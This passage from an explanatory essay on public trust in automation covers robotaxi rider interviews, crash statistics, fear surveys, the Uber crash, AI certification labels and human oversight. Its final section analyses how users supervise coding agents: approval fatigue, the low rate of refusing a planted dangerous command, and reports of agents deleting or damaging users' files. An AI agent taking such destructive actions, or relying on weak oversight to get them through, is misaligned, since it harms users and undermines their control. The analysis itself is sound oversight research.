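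A permit is reliable evidence of safety only if the authorities' checks are thorough. Visible caution is weaker evidence, since a slow car can still fail to detect a pedestrian. Emergency equipment does not appear among the sources of trust, perhaps because riders hardly knew it was there. One rider said she assumed the car had something for emergencies but had not seen it.

One rider complained that operators suspend the service in extreme weather and stay in their "comfort zone" instead of testing the limits of the software. Deng and He suggest that passengers may see such suspensions as avoidance and trust the cars less. But the same man trusted the software "very much" because he knew its limits, so his complaint seems to be more about the company's ambition than the safety of his next ride. An operator that has tested its sensors only in clear weather should suspend the service in fog.

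People also disagreed about cautious driving. One woman preferred it to late-night rides with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights. Another remembered a robotaxi that kept letting others go and stood still for more than 30 minutes. A third rider said other drivers cut in because they know a robotaxi won't compete with them. Drivers in the merging experiment similarly learned to block a car that always gave way.

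All the interviewees were between 19 and 29, and all had chosen to ride, so they can't explain why other people refuse. Their choice to ride also doesn't prove that they trusted the cars at first. Many began out of curiosity or because it was cheap, and one paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 by taxi.

### Crash rates

The riders Deng and He quote on trust cite no crash figures, although one was reassured by not having heard of any accidents. Most of the published figures concern Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison by Kusano and colleagues, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway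 Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the latest figures, which are Waymo's own.

| Comparison with human drivers | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer crashes reported to police, 80% fewer with a reported injury |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
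| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer crashes causing injury |

Waymo expresses its latest result as 841 fewer injury crashes. The number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, and the number that Waymo had, follow from the percentage:

841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026

1,026 − 841 = 185

The reduction in injury crashes hardly changed between the first comparison and the last, but the evidence for it became much stronger. On Waymo's latest benchmark, human drivers would have had about 27 injury crashes in 7.1 million miles, so an 80 per cent reduction leaves about five. Two more crashes would have cut the reduction to about 73 per cent, but would make almost no difference at 271 million miles.

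The comparison with human drivers depends on which humans and which crashes the researchers count. Many people drive old cars without modern safety equipment, so the insurance study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, and still found 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. An average can also hide differences between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the IIHS result.

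Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in about three over Waymo's 271 million miles. The figures also cover only Waymo, so a passenger in Wuhan can't use them to judge Apollo Go.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists. A survey of passengers would miss these people, who never chose to rely on a robotaxi.

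### Fear of self-driving cars

The American motoring association AAA has for years asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The table combines results from *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018), *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019), *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* (Carlist) and *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (FI Showroom, 2025).

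| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Early 2019 | More than 70% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving vehicles was higher in 2025 than in 2022, even though researchers had by then published favourable crash comparisons covering more than 25 million miles. Fear fell in the last two years of the series, and Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9 to 13 per cent in 2025.

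The mismatch doesn't prove that people misjudged Waymo. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and many drivers may have been thinking of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that Carlist mentions in its report on the 2023 increase. Someone could reasonably fear an unknown company's car and still trust Waymo's.

Most people remain uneasy about driverless cars, according to polls from 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Seven per cent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 71 per cent would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy.

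People sensibly distinguish between driving conditions. Neiss reports that Americans in an April 2026 survey were most comfortable with driverless cars on low-speed roads and least comfortable with them in snow or ice. When YouGov polled 1,002 Americans in August 2025, 29 per cent said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, 11 per cent said they would be comfortable in any conditions, and 53 per cent said they would not be comfortable under any circumstances.

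Better crash figures may not persuade everyone in that last group. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners are uncomfortable with such cars, even though they tend to think the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American survey from March 2026 in which trust remained limited even when people imagined the cars were completely safe. Some objections have little to do with safety. In a late 2021 survey described in HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars*, 85 per cent expected ride-hailing and delivery workers to lose their jobs because of the cars.

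People's opinion of a service and their interest in using it can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. A person might dislike what she reads about Waymo and still book a ride because it now operates in her city and her usual taxi is late.

### Riders and people who have never ridden

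Few people have experience of driverless cars. Pew found that 5 per cent of American adults ever ride in one. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) gives the same figure for recent robotaxi use in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates.

TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 Americans and found that people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were roughly three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding in one alone. It calls experience the strongest predictor of comfort, which an operator could easily take to mean that a first ride makes people more comfortable.

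But people who are already comfortable with robotaxis are more likely to ride in one. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 250 are comfortable and 750 are not. If 30 of the comfortable people and 15 of the others take a ride, two-thirds of the riders will be comfortable, compared with 23 per cent of the non-riders (220 of 955). Riders will be almost three times as likely to be comfortable, even if riding changes no one's mind.

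Frequent riders are an even more self-selected group, because people who have a frightening first trip may not take a second. One of the men Deng and He interviewed had ridden more than 100 times and said his early worries about lost signals and flat batteries had faded. His trust probably grew with experience, but someone whose car lost its signal on the third ride might have stopped using the service.

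An operator could measure the effect of riding on trust by recruiting people who have never ridden and giving a randomly chosen half of them a free trip. If it questioned everyone a month later, including those who hadn't used their free trip, the difference between the two groups would show the effect of the offer. It should also ask them how the cars cope with fog or roadworks, to check whether their judgement had improved too.

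### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and the operator had been looking at a phone.

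Uber suspended its road tests, and Arizona's governor then withdrew the company's permission to test in the state. Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour. It relied on the safety operator to brake, but the system was not designed to alert her. The public learned this from the NTSB's preliminary report in late May. In its final findings in November 2019, the agency gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

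Korosec reports that the fall in fear during 2017 reversed after the crash. AAA published the survey showing this reversal on 22 May, just before the NTSB's preliminary report, so respondents were not reacting to the news about the disabled brakes. The survey can't isolate the effect of this crash, because other incidents were widely reported, including a fatal Tesla crash in the same month. Fear was still higher in early 2019 than before Herzberg's death, but nobody knows how much of the increase was due to the Uber crash.

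The crash gave people a good reason to trust Uber's test cars less. It was weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which used different software and procedures. AAA did not ask about individual companies, so its survey can't show whether drivers distinguished between them.

A safety operator may reassure the public, but a person who watches a car drive itself for hours can stop paying attention, as drivers did in the simulators. Uber had removed automatic braking and relied instead on an operator who was likely to become inattentive in this way.

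### A ferry in Trondheim

The Uber crash involved failures by an operator, a company and a state government. Glomsrud and Bach (2023), in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, argue that all the parties who depend on an autonomous system also need to be able to trust one another. Their example is an electric passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry was not yet fully autonomous in 2023, so they consider how a driverless version would work.

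| Who trusts | Whom they trust, and for what | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Builders and regulators, to make the ferry safe | Their lives |
| Crew on shore | Builders and regulators, to provide a ferry they can supervise | Their peace of mind after an accident |
| Builders | Suppliers to deliver what they claim, and passengers to use the ferry properly | Money, through liability |
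| Regulators | Builders to follow the rules, and operators to run the ferry as approved | Their reputation |

Passengers have the most to lose and are probably the least able to check anything. Too much trust between the other parties can also endanger passengers. A regulator might assume that the builder has tested a part, while the builder assumes that the supplier has. Glomsrud and Bach say that people who trust "correctly" keep following rules and carrying out checks. Their example of overtrust is an operator who skips the boarding checklist because he relies so much on the technology.

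In trials, potential passengers became uncertain when the ferry suddenly stopped on the water for no clear reason, and they wanted to know what was happening. Stopping may well have been the safe thing to do, as it was for the robotaxis that held back in traffic, but passengers could not tell whether it was a precaution or a fault. They also worried about crime and vandalism on a boat without crew, and discussed cameras and a way to contact someone on shore.

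Glomsrud and Bach call assurance "the only proven and available way" to foster trust of the correct kind. Both work for DNV, which sells assurance and helped develop the assurance process for this ferry, although they declare no conflict of interest. Their paper does not compare passengers who received assurance with passengers who did not. In the experiment with the investment adviser, a certificate from TÜV did not raise trust.

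In an example illustrating the proposal, a fictional commuter called Bob decides not to try the ferry because his friend Alice felt unsafe on it. He changes his mind after a new colleague, Carol, explains the safety mechanisms in detail. Carol helped develop the ferry, so she is well informed but hardly neutral. Bob hasn't inspected the ferry or its safety case, so his trust in the ferry depends largely on his trust in her. DNV would be in much the same position as Carol if the ferry's builder paid it to assess the ferry.

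### Sharing with strangers

Researchers in Sweden found that people discussing how to share a small driverless pod cared less about its technical abilities than about the other people involved. The researchers held seven online workshops with 22 people aged 15 to 75 from the outskirts of Gothenburg. The members of each group already had something in common, such as being neighbours or teammates. Participants marked stops on a map of their own area and planned journeys to school, sport and the pub.

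Many said they would trust the pod more if friends or other local people used it. Their main fear was being stuck inside with a drunk or threatening stranger. Teenagers said they sit near the driver on a bus because the driver can hear what is going on and throw someone off. Parents wanted to know who else was in the pod with their children, and whether the children had got out at the right stop. People therefore proposed identity checks, cameras, private bookings and pods that served only a particular club, as well as emergency stop buttons. They became more willing to overlook their doubts when they thought of something useful the pod could do, such as helping elderly neighbours get about.

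The researchers had asked groups of acquaintances about sharing a vehicle, so it isn't surprising that the participants talked about other people. None of them had ridden in the pod or seen it fail, and they might have said more about its technical abilities if they had just felt it brake too late. However, the Norwegian ferry passengers raised similar worries about crime.

A human driver can also be a threat. One woman whom Deng and He interviewed had argued with taxi drivers late at night, and she felt safer in robotaxis because they had no driver. A shared pod would have no driver either, but she might be alone in it with a stranger, so she might prefer a bus no matter how well the pod drove.

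## Public surveys and certification labels

Most people who use AI depend on companies and regulators whose work they can't check. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked 48,340 people in 47 countries whether they trust AI and what would make them trust it more. The University of Melbourne led the online survey, which ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped pay for it.

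Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of AI: systems that generate content on request, systems that help doctors diagnose and treat patients, systems that inform hiring and promotion, or AI in general. None of these was a vehicle or a robot, so the polls on driverless cars are still a better guide to public opinion about those cars.

In an international survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI and 72 per cent accepted its use. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39 per cent) than in emerging ones (57 per cent). People had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety and security. The team had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people there have since become less trusting of AI and more worried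 about it.

### Laws that most people have not heard of

In the same survey, 83 per cent of people were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic to 49 per cent in China. The Czech figure is striking because the country is in the European Union, whose AI Act came into force in August 2024, as In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes. A law can make AI safer even if people have never heard of it, but it can hardly reassure them directly.

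Yet 43 per cent thought that current laws and safeguards were adequate. Since only 17 per cent knew of any law or policy, at least 26 per cent held this view without knowing of one. Perhaps they assumed that anything on sale has passed some inspection. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) warns that people often assume without good reason that AI products have such safeguards.

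### What people say would reassure them

The survey asked whether each of eight forms of assurance would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Overall, 83 per cent agreed.

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if..." | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can refuse to let it use their data | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff to use it responsibly and safely | 84% |
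| People can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party has assured it | 74% |

The first seven figures are too close together for their order to mean much, but independent assurance is eight points below the next lowest. The survey did not include a question about people's reasons. Some may not know what independent assurance involves, and others may doubt that an auditor is independent if the developer pays for the audit.

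KPMG sells assurance, so it gains if companies believe that assurance creates trust. In the university's press release, KPMG's global head of AI linked the findings to the firm's "Trusted AI" work for clients. But the university's researchers led the design and analysis, and the lowest figure they reported was for the kind of service KPMG sells, so there is little sign that they adjusted the results to suit the firm. Their interpretation, given in the heading "Organizational assurance mechanisms enhance trust in AI systems", is more doubtful because they had not measured anyone's trust with and without such mechanisms.

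People who say they would trust a system more if it were monitored are predicting their own reactions, and they may be wrong. They are also likely to agree when asked, because few people would say that monitoring makes a system harder to trust. In the password-manager survey, three-quarters of respondents welcomed a certificate from an organisation that the researchers had invented. Tausch and colleagues cite another survey, in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing one. In their own experiment, a certificate made no reliable difference to trust.

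In the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share of people who said that assurance would make them more willing to trust AI has risen from 72 to 80 per cent since 2022, while trust has fallen. People may want more checks because they are becoming more worried. Their answers are therefore good evidence of public demand for assurance, but not of how much trust assurance would produce.

### Confidence in institutions

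Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model to find out which attitudes best predict trust in AI. For each attitude, the model estimates how strongly trust is associated with it among people whose other attitudes are alike. The strongest predictor, at 0.62, combined the belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits came next, at 0.23. The estimate was 0.11 for knowledge of AI, which included training and people's ratings of their own understanding, and −0.08 for concern about risks.

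Such figures are usually taken to mean that an otherwise typical person whose confidence in institutions is one standard deviation above average (roughly the top sixth) tends to have trust 0.62 standard deviations above average. If she were instead that far above average in knowledge, her trust would tend to be only 0.11 standard deviations above average.

The researchers call these factors "drivers" of trust, but respondents answered all the questions at the same time, so the model can't show what caused what. Confidence in institutions could produce trust in AI, as Luhmann's account would suggest. But trust in AI could also produce confidence in institutions, if someone who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble concludes that it must be properly regulated. Low awareness of the law makes this second explanation more plausible, since many people can't have based their trust on rules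 they didn't know existed. A generally trusting person would also give high ratings to both AI and the institutions.

The questions also overlap. Agreeing that technology companies will use AI in the public's best interests is close to saying "I trust AI", so a strong association between the two answers is unsurprising.

The low figure for knowledge is consistent with the studies of drivers who read about cruise control. Those drivers learned when a particular system would fail, whereas the survey measured general familiarity with AI. A person can know a great deal about chatbots without knowing how a shuttle's sensors perform in fog.

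Other research gives some support to the idea that institutions matter. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, which examined a welfare case in Norway, also identifies high trust in government as a factor behind positive views of AI. Similarly, Wischnewski and colleagues found that the seals they tested raised trust only among people who trusted the issuer. But the researchers controlled only who saw a seal, not who trusted the issuer, and people who trust institutions may differ in other ways.

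Few people know about AI laws, so it would be easy to test directly whether learning about one changes people's trust. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of their participants about a law that already applies in their country, then ask everyone how much they trust the systems it covers.

### Showing people a label

A certification label is a simpler way to tell people that a system has been checked. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, chosen to match the census. Labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, though, labels seemed to ease worries about data more than worries about performance, which would be a shuttle passenger's main concern.

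*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation, and others did not. The second experiment added a more detailed label that listed seven European requirements for trustworthy AI. In the third, the system either assessed applications for jobs or degrees, or recommended music or television series.

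The table shows how much higher people rated the labelled systems on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People in the experiment | Label | Rise in trust in the system's competence | Rise in trust in its benevolence and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Second | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 |
| Third | 846 | Detailed | About 0.8 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

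The third experiment gives the most believable estimate because the researchers requested a representative British sample. For the first two, they recruited participants through social media and direct messages, and most were in their twenties. A rise of almost a point is still large. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no reliable difference between high and low stakes.

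Part of the gap may come from the comparison group, who learned in the third experiment that some AI systems have a trustworthiness label and that this one did not. They may have marked the system down, as employers might do with an applicant who "has not received a reference". People who had seen a labelled system also trusted the next, unlabelled one less.

The detailed label raised trust more than the simple one, but it only named the seven requirements, without test results or other evidence of how well MyJob met them. People who saw a label were also more inclined to agree that the system "cares about my well-being", although an expert panel's approval of the software is weak evidence for that.

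These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which certificates and seals generally did not raise trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed. The results may differ because the researchers described the labels differently. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had verified that the labelled system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told participants that an outside body had tested the investment adviser, but that this did not ensure it functioned correctly. Labels may raise trust most when nobody mentions what they don't guarantee. The experiments also differed in other ways, so testing this would require showing the same label with and without the warning.

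*The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), the only one of these studies about cars, tested wording rather than a certificate. The label "trustworthy AI" did not significantly change whether people thought car technologies abuse the information and advantage they have over their users.

### Labels on good and bad systems

A useful label would raise trust in good systems without raising it in bad ones. Most of the experiments can't show whether labels do this, because the systems were imaginary and had no actual quality for the label to match.

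In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one showing a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy. Trust rose with the level. The data were more than 10^44 times as likely if the level affected trust as if it did not, but this figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Trust also rose with the level in Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment, which had 100 participants and used a traffic-light label for general trustworthiness.

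People in these studies could use labels to distinguish between products. But each person in the 2025 study saw all three levels, which made it obvious that the ratings were supposed to differ. People also trusted products with written labels more than products with coloured ones, even though both kinds carried the same information.

In both studies, people trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate label. Pfeuffer calls this a bias, but it might also be a reasonable guess, since someone who knows nothing about a fridge has little reason to think it unusually good or bad. The guess would be poor if makers of good fridges all applied for labels and makers of bad fridges did not. Pfeuffer prefers labels with several levels partly because a missing pass-or-fail label could mean either that the product failed or that nobody assessed it.

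OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some people had a certified system and others an uncertified one, and the systems also varied in reliability. Before using their system, people with a certified one trusted it more (3.53 versus 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. They could not yet know whether it was reliable, so certification also led to some unwarranted trust in the unreliable systems.

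That advantage disappeared with use. Reliability became the strongest influence on trust, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, which lowered their trust further. Something similar happened to the drivers who had read an idealised description of cruise control. This finding is reassuring for systems that fail often and harmlessly, because users can correct their misplaced trust. But a shuttle passenger might take hundreds of smooth rides before experiencing a failure that the certificate should have prevented.

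The consultancy also reports that certification led people using an unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often, and interprets this as better judgement. But people who followed all the advice would also score well on that measure. Participants would show better judgement only if they also rejected wrong advice at least as often as before, and the summary gives no figure for that.

People may also misunderstand what a label certifies, as some did with the password manager's green icon. Tausch and colleagues describe research on the WebTrust seal from the early days of online shopping. The seal covered a website's business and security practices but not its products, yet shoppers who saw it expected the products to be better.

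Labels could make it harder to tell good systems from bad. Tausch and colleagues suggest that their results may reflect a "trust tipping point", above which a label no longer raises trust. If so, labelling every shuttle would raise trust in the ones that looked doubtful but do little for those people already trusted, so the difference in trust would shrink. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes the theory slightly differently, with labels working best on moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes.

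### Promising a human overseer

Companies and governments can also promise that a person will oversee the system. A 2021 experiment by Aoki suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is "in the loop", meaning that someone can check or change its decisions. Whether the promise should reassure them depends on how well that person catches mistakes.

Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova with 292 students at ETH, a leading technical university. The experiment compared fully automated decisions with decisions that a human monitored. Human monitoring made the students more willing to use the automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

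Here a safeguard increased reliance on a system while making it perform worse. The students may have had other reasons to want a human involved, such as having someone to complain to, and might have accepted some extra errors in return. But an organisation that tracked only how many people used its system would have counted the change as a success.

A system can also have the human oversight it promises and still get little protection from it. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a human overseer, who was looking at a phone. In the Melbourne survey, 84 per cent of people said they would be more willing to trust a system that let humans correct or override it, but the survey had no question about how alert they expected those humans to be.

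Certifiers could deal with this by testing the person and the machine together. OwnYourAI summarises a separate interview study in which experts recommended joint testing for medical AI. A certifier would measure how many errors a doctor makes with the system's help, instead of testing the software alone and assuming the doctor will catch its mistakes. For a shuttle, the test would include a remote operator who had been watching uneventful journeys for several hours.

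### When a label deserves trust

The main objection to labels is that they can raise trust regardless of what they certify or whether anyone has checked the system properly. Defenders can reply, as with safety proofs, that people can leave the checking to competent inspectors. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that users often can't verify a system's quality either before or after they use it. If inspectors refuse labels to unsafe systems and punish companies that fake the labels, a person who just looks for the label will usually choose well.

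How much someone can learn from a label depends on how strict the inspectors are and which companies apply. Suppose 60 of 100 shuttle systems are safe. A strict certifier approves 90 per cent of the safe systems it examines and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, while a lax certifier approves 90 per cent of both.

| | Labelled systems that are safe | Unlabelled systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Strict certifier, every company applies | 54 of 58 (93%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
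| Lax certifier, every company applies | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Strict certifier, half of each group applies | 27 of 29 (93%) | 33 of 71 (46%) |

The lax certifier's label gives no information about safety, because labelled and unlabelled systems are equally likely to be safe. Passengers would see the same sticker in every case, and the experiments suggest that it might raise their trust by the same amount. Studying only passengers therefore can't show whether a label is doing any good, and somebody also has to check how often the certifier is wrong.

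The last row shows why a voluntary label is harder to use. Passengers can still rely on labelled systems, but nearly half of the unlabelled ones are also safe, and their makers did not apply for the label. If people reacted as they did in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, those companies would lose trust that their systems deserved. Compulsory certification would avoid this. In the interview study that OwnYourAI summarises, experts and ordinary users both wanted it for high-risk AI, along with tests in real conditions and frequent rechecking. Rechecking matters because a software update can make an approved shuttle unsafe while it still carries the label.

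Even a strict certifier can produce what Salehi Fathabadi calls certification theatre if the standard leaves out what people are worried about. People also have to trust the certifier. In the Melbourne survey, 40 per cent of respondents had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, while respondents had much more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions. The question was not about certification, but people who distrust a government's own use of AI may also be slow to trust its certification of other organisations' AI.

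Passengers who trust labels without following the inspectors' work won't notice if the inspectors become careless. Certifiers could publish how often labelled shuttles crash or need rescuing, and regulators could suspend a certifier whose record is poor. Few passengers would read the figures, but journalists and rival certifiers would have good reason to.

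## Software agents that ask for permission

Certification happens before anyone uses a system, but the user of a software agent can decide how much to rely on it while it works. These agents are programs that use a language model and can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex mainly write software, while OpenClaw, an open-source agent, also handles everyday jobs such as email.

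Suppose a designer asks an agent to clear old files off her laptop and email a client the final version of a brochure. The agent lists her folders, picks out files that look old and proposes a command to delete them. A box displays the command, and she can allow it once, allow all such commands from now on, or refuse. If she allows it, the agent runs the command, reads the result and proposes the next step. A long job can involve hundreds of steps.

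The box is a permission prompt, one of several safety mechanisms that she may come across.

| Mechanism | What it does | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Pauses the agent until the user allows an action | She may not read or understand the command |
| Sandbox (a restricted environment) | Keeps the agent to certain files and connections | Many jobs need something outside it |
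| Automatic reviewer | A second model blocks actions that look dangerous | It misses some of them |
| Activity log | Records what the agent did | She finds out afterwards, if she reads it |
| Undo | Restores files from a backup or an earlier version | It cannot recall an email |
| Interruption | Stops the agent partway through | She has to be watching |

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers supervised agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Permission prompts are therefore only part of how people supervise agents.

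### Approvals and interruptions

Approving an agent's action is a form of reliance, whatever the user feels about the agent, and the company that runs the agent can count approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such counts for Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent asked before every command unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let every action run with automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

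Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

A change in how people supervise an agent can increase both automatic approvals and interruptions, so an increase in the first doesn't necessarily mean more trust, nor an increase in the second less. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, three of which are mistakes. A new user reads each command and refuses those three, so she never has to interrupt. An experienced user lets every command run automatically, watches the screen and stops the agent three times. Both users catch every mistake, but the experienced user has more automatic approvals and more interruptions. Anthropic interprets its data as reflecting this kind of change in supervision.

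Interrupting an agent is less safe than refusing it permission, because the action has already started. The designer can restore a deleted draft but can't take back an email to her client. This may rarely matter, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents on its wider service are irreversible. But interrupting also depends on somebody watching. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

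The figures are also compatible with less careful supervision. They are averages over many users, so they don't show that the people who approve everything also interrupt. Some may approve everything and leave the agent unattended. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more correction, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Not every interruption is a sign of vigilance, either. People interrupted to supply missing information or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, but in 17 per cent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent because they already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder, a news site that reported the figures, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

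Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits well-calibrated trust, in which people rely on an agent more as it performs better. But nobody matched the interventions to the agent's mistakes, so staff could also have been missing more mistakes.

### Prompts that people stop reading

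A prompt protects the user only if she considers it, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading them. Researchers call this prompt fatigue or approval fatigue. Users accept 93 per cent of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a job. They may read plans more closely than commands, or want the work done differently.

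A better test is whether people refuse a command they should refuse. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

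The decline fits prompt fatigue, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about five in six testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. They were working in a test environment, where deleting a file would have done them no harm, and may have assumed that approving the command was safe. A developer might be more careful with her own files.

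Other studies suggest that people are often inattentive outside the laboratory too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants had used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of prompts.

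Standing permissions like these have a more lasting effect than a single careless click. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Some rules allowed any command. Others allowed any Python program, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files.

Reading a permission prompt may not help if the prompt doesn't show the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. One prompt asked to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approval would have allowed any code in the script to run. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because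 they leave out the cases where it caused no damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command, and that richer displays, such as a plan or a preview of the changes, are rarer.

### Fewer prompts, or better ones

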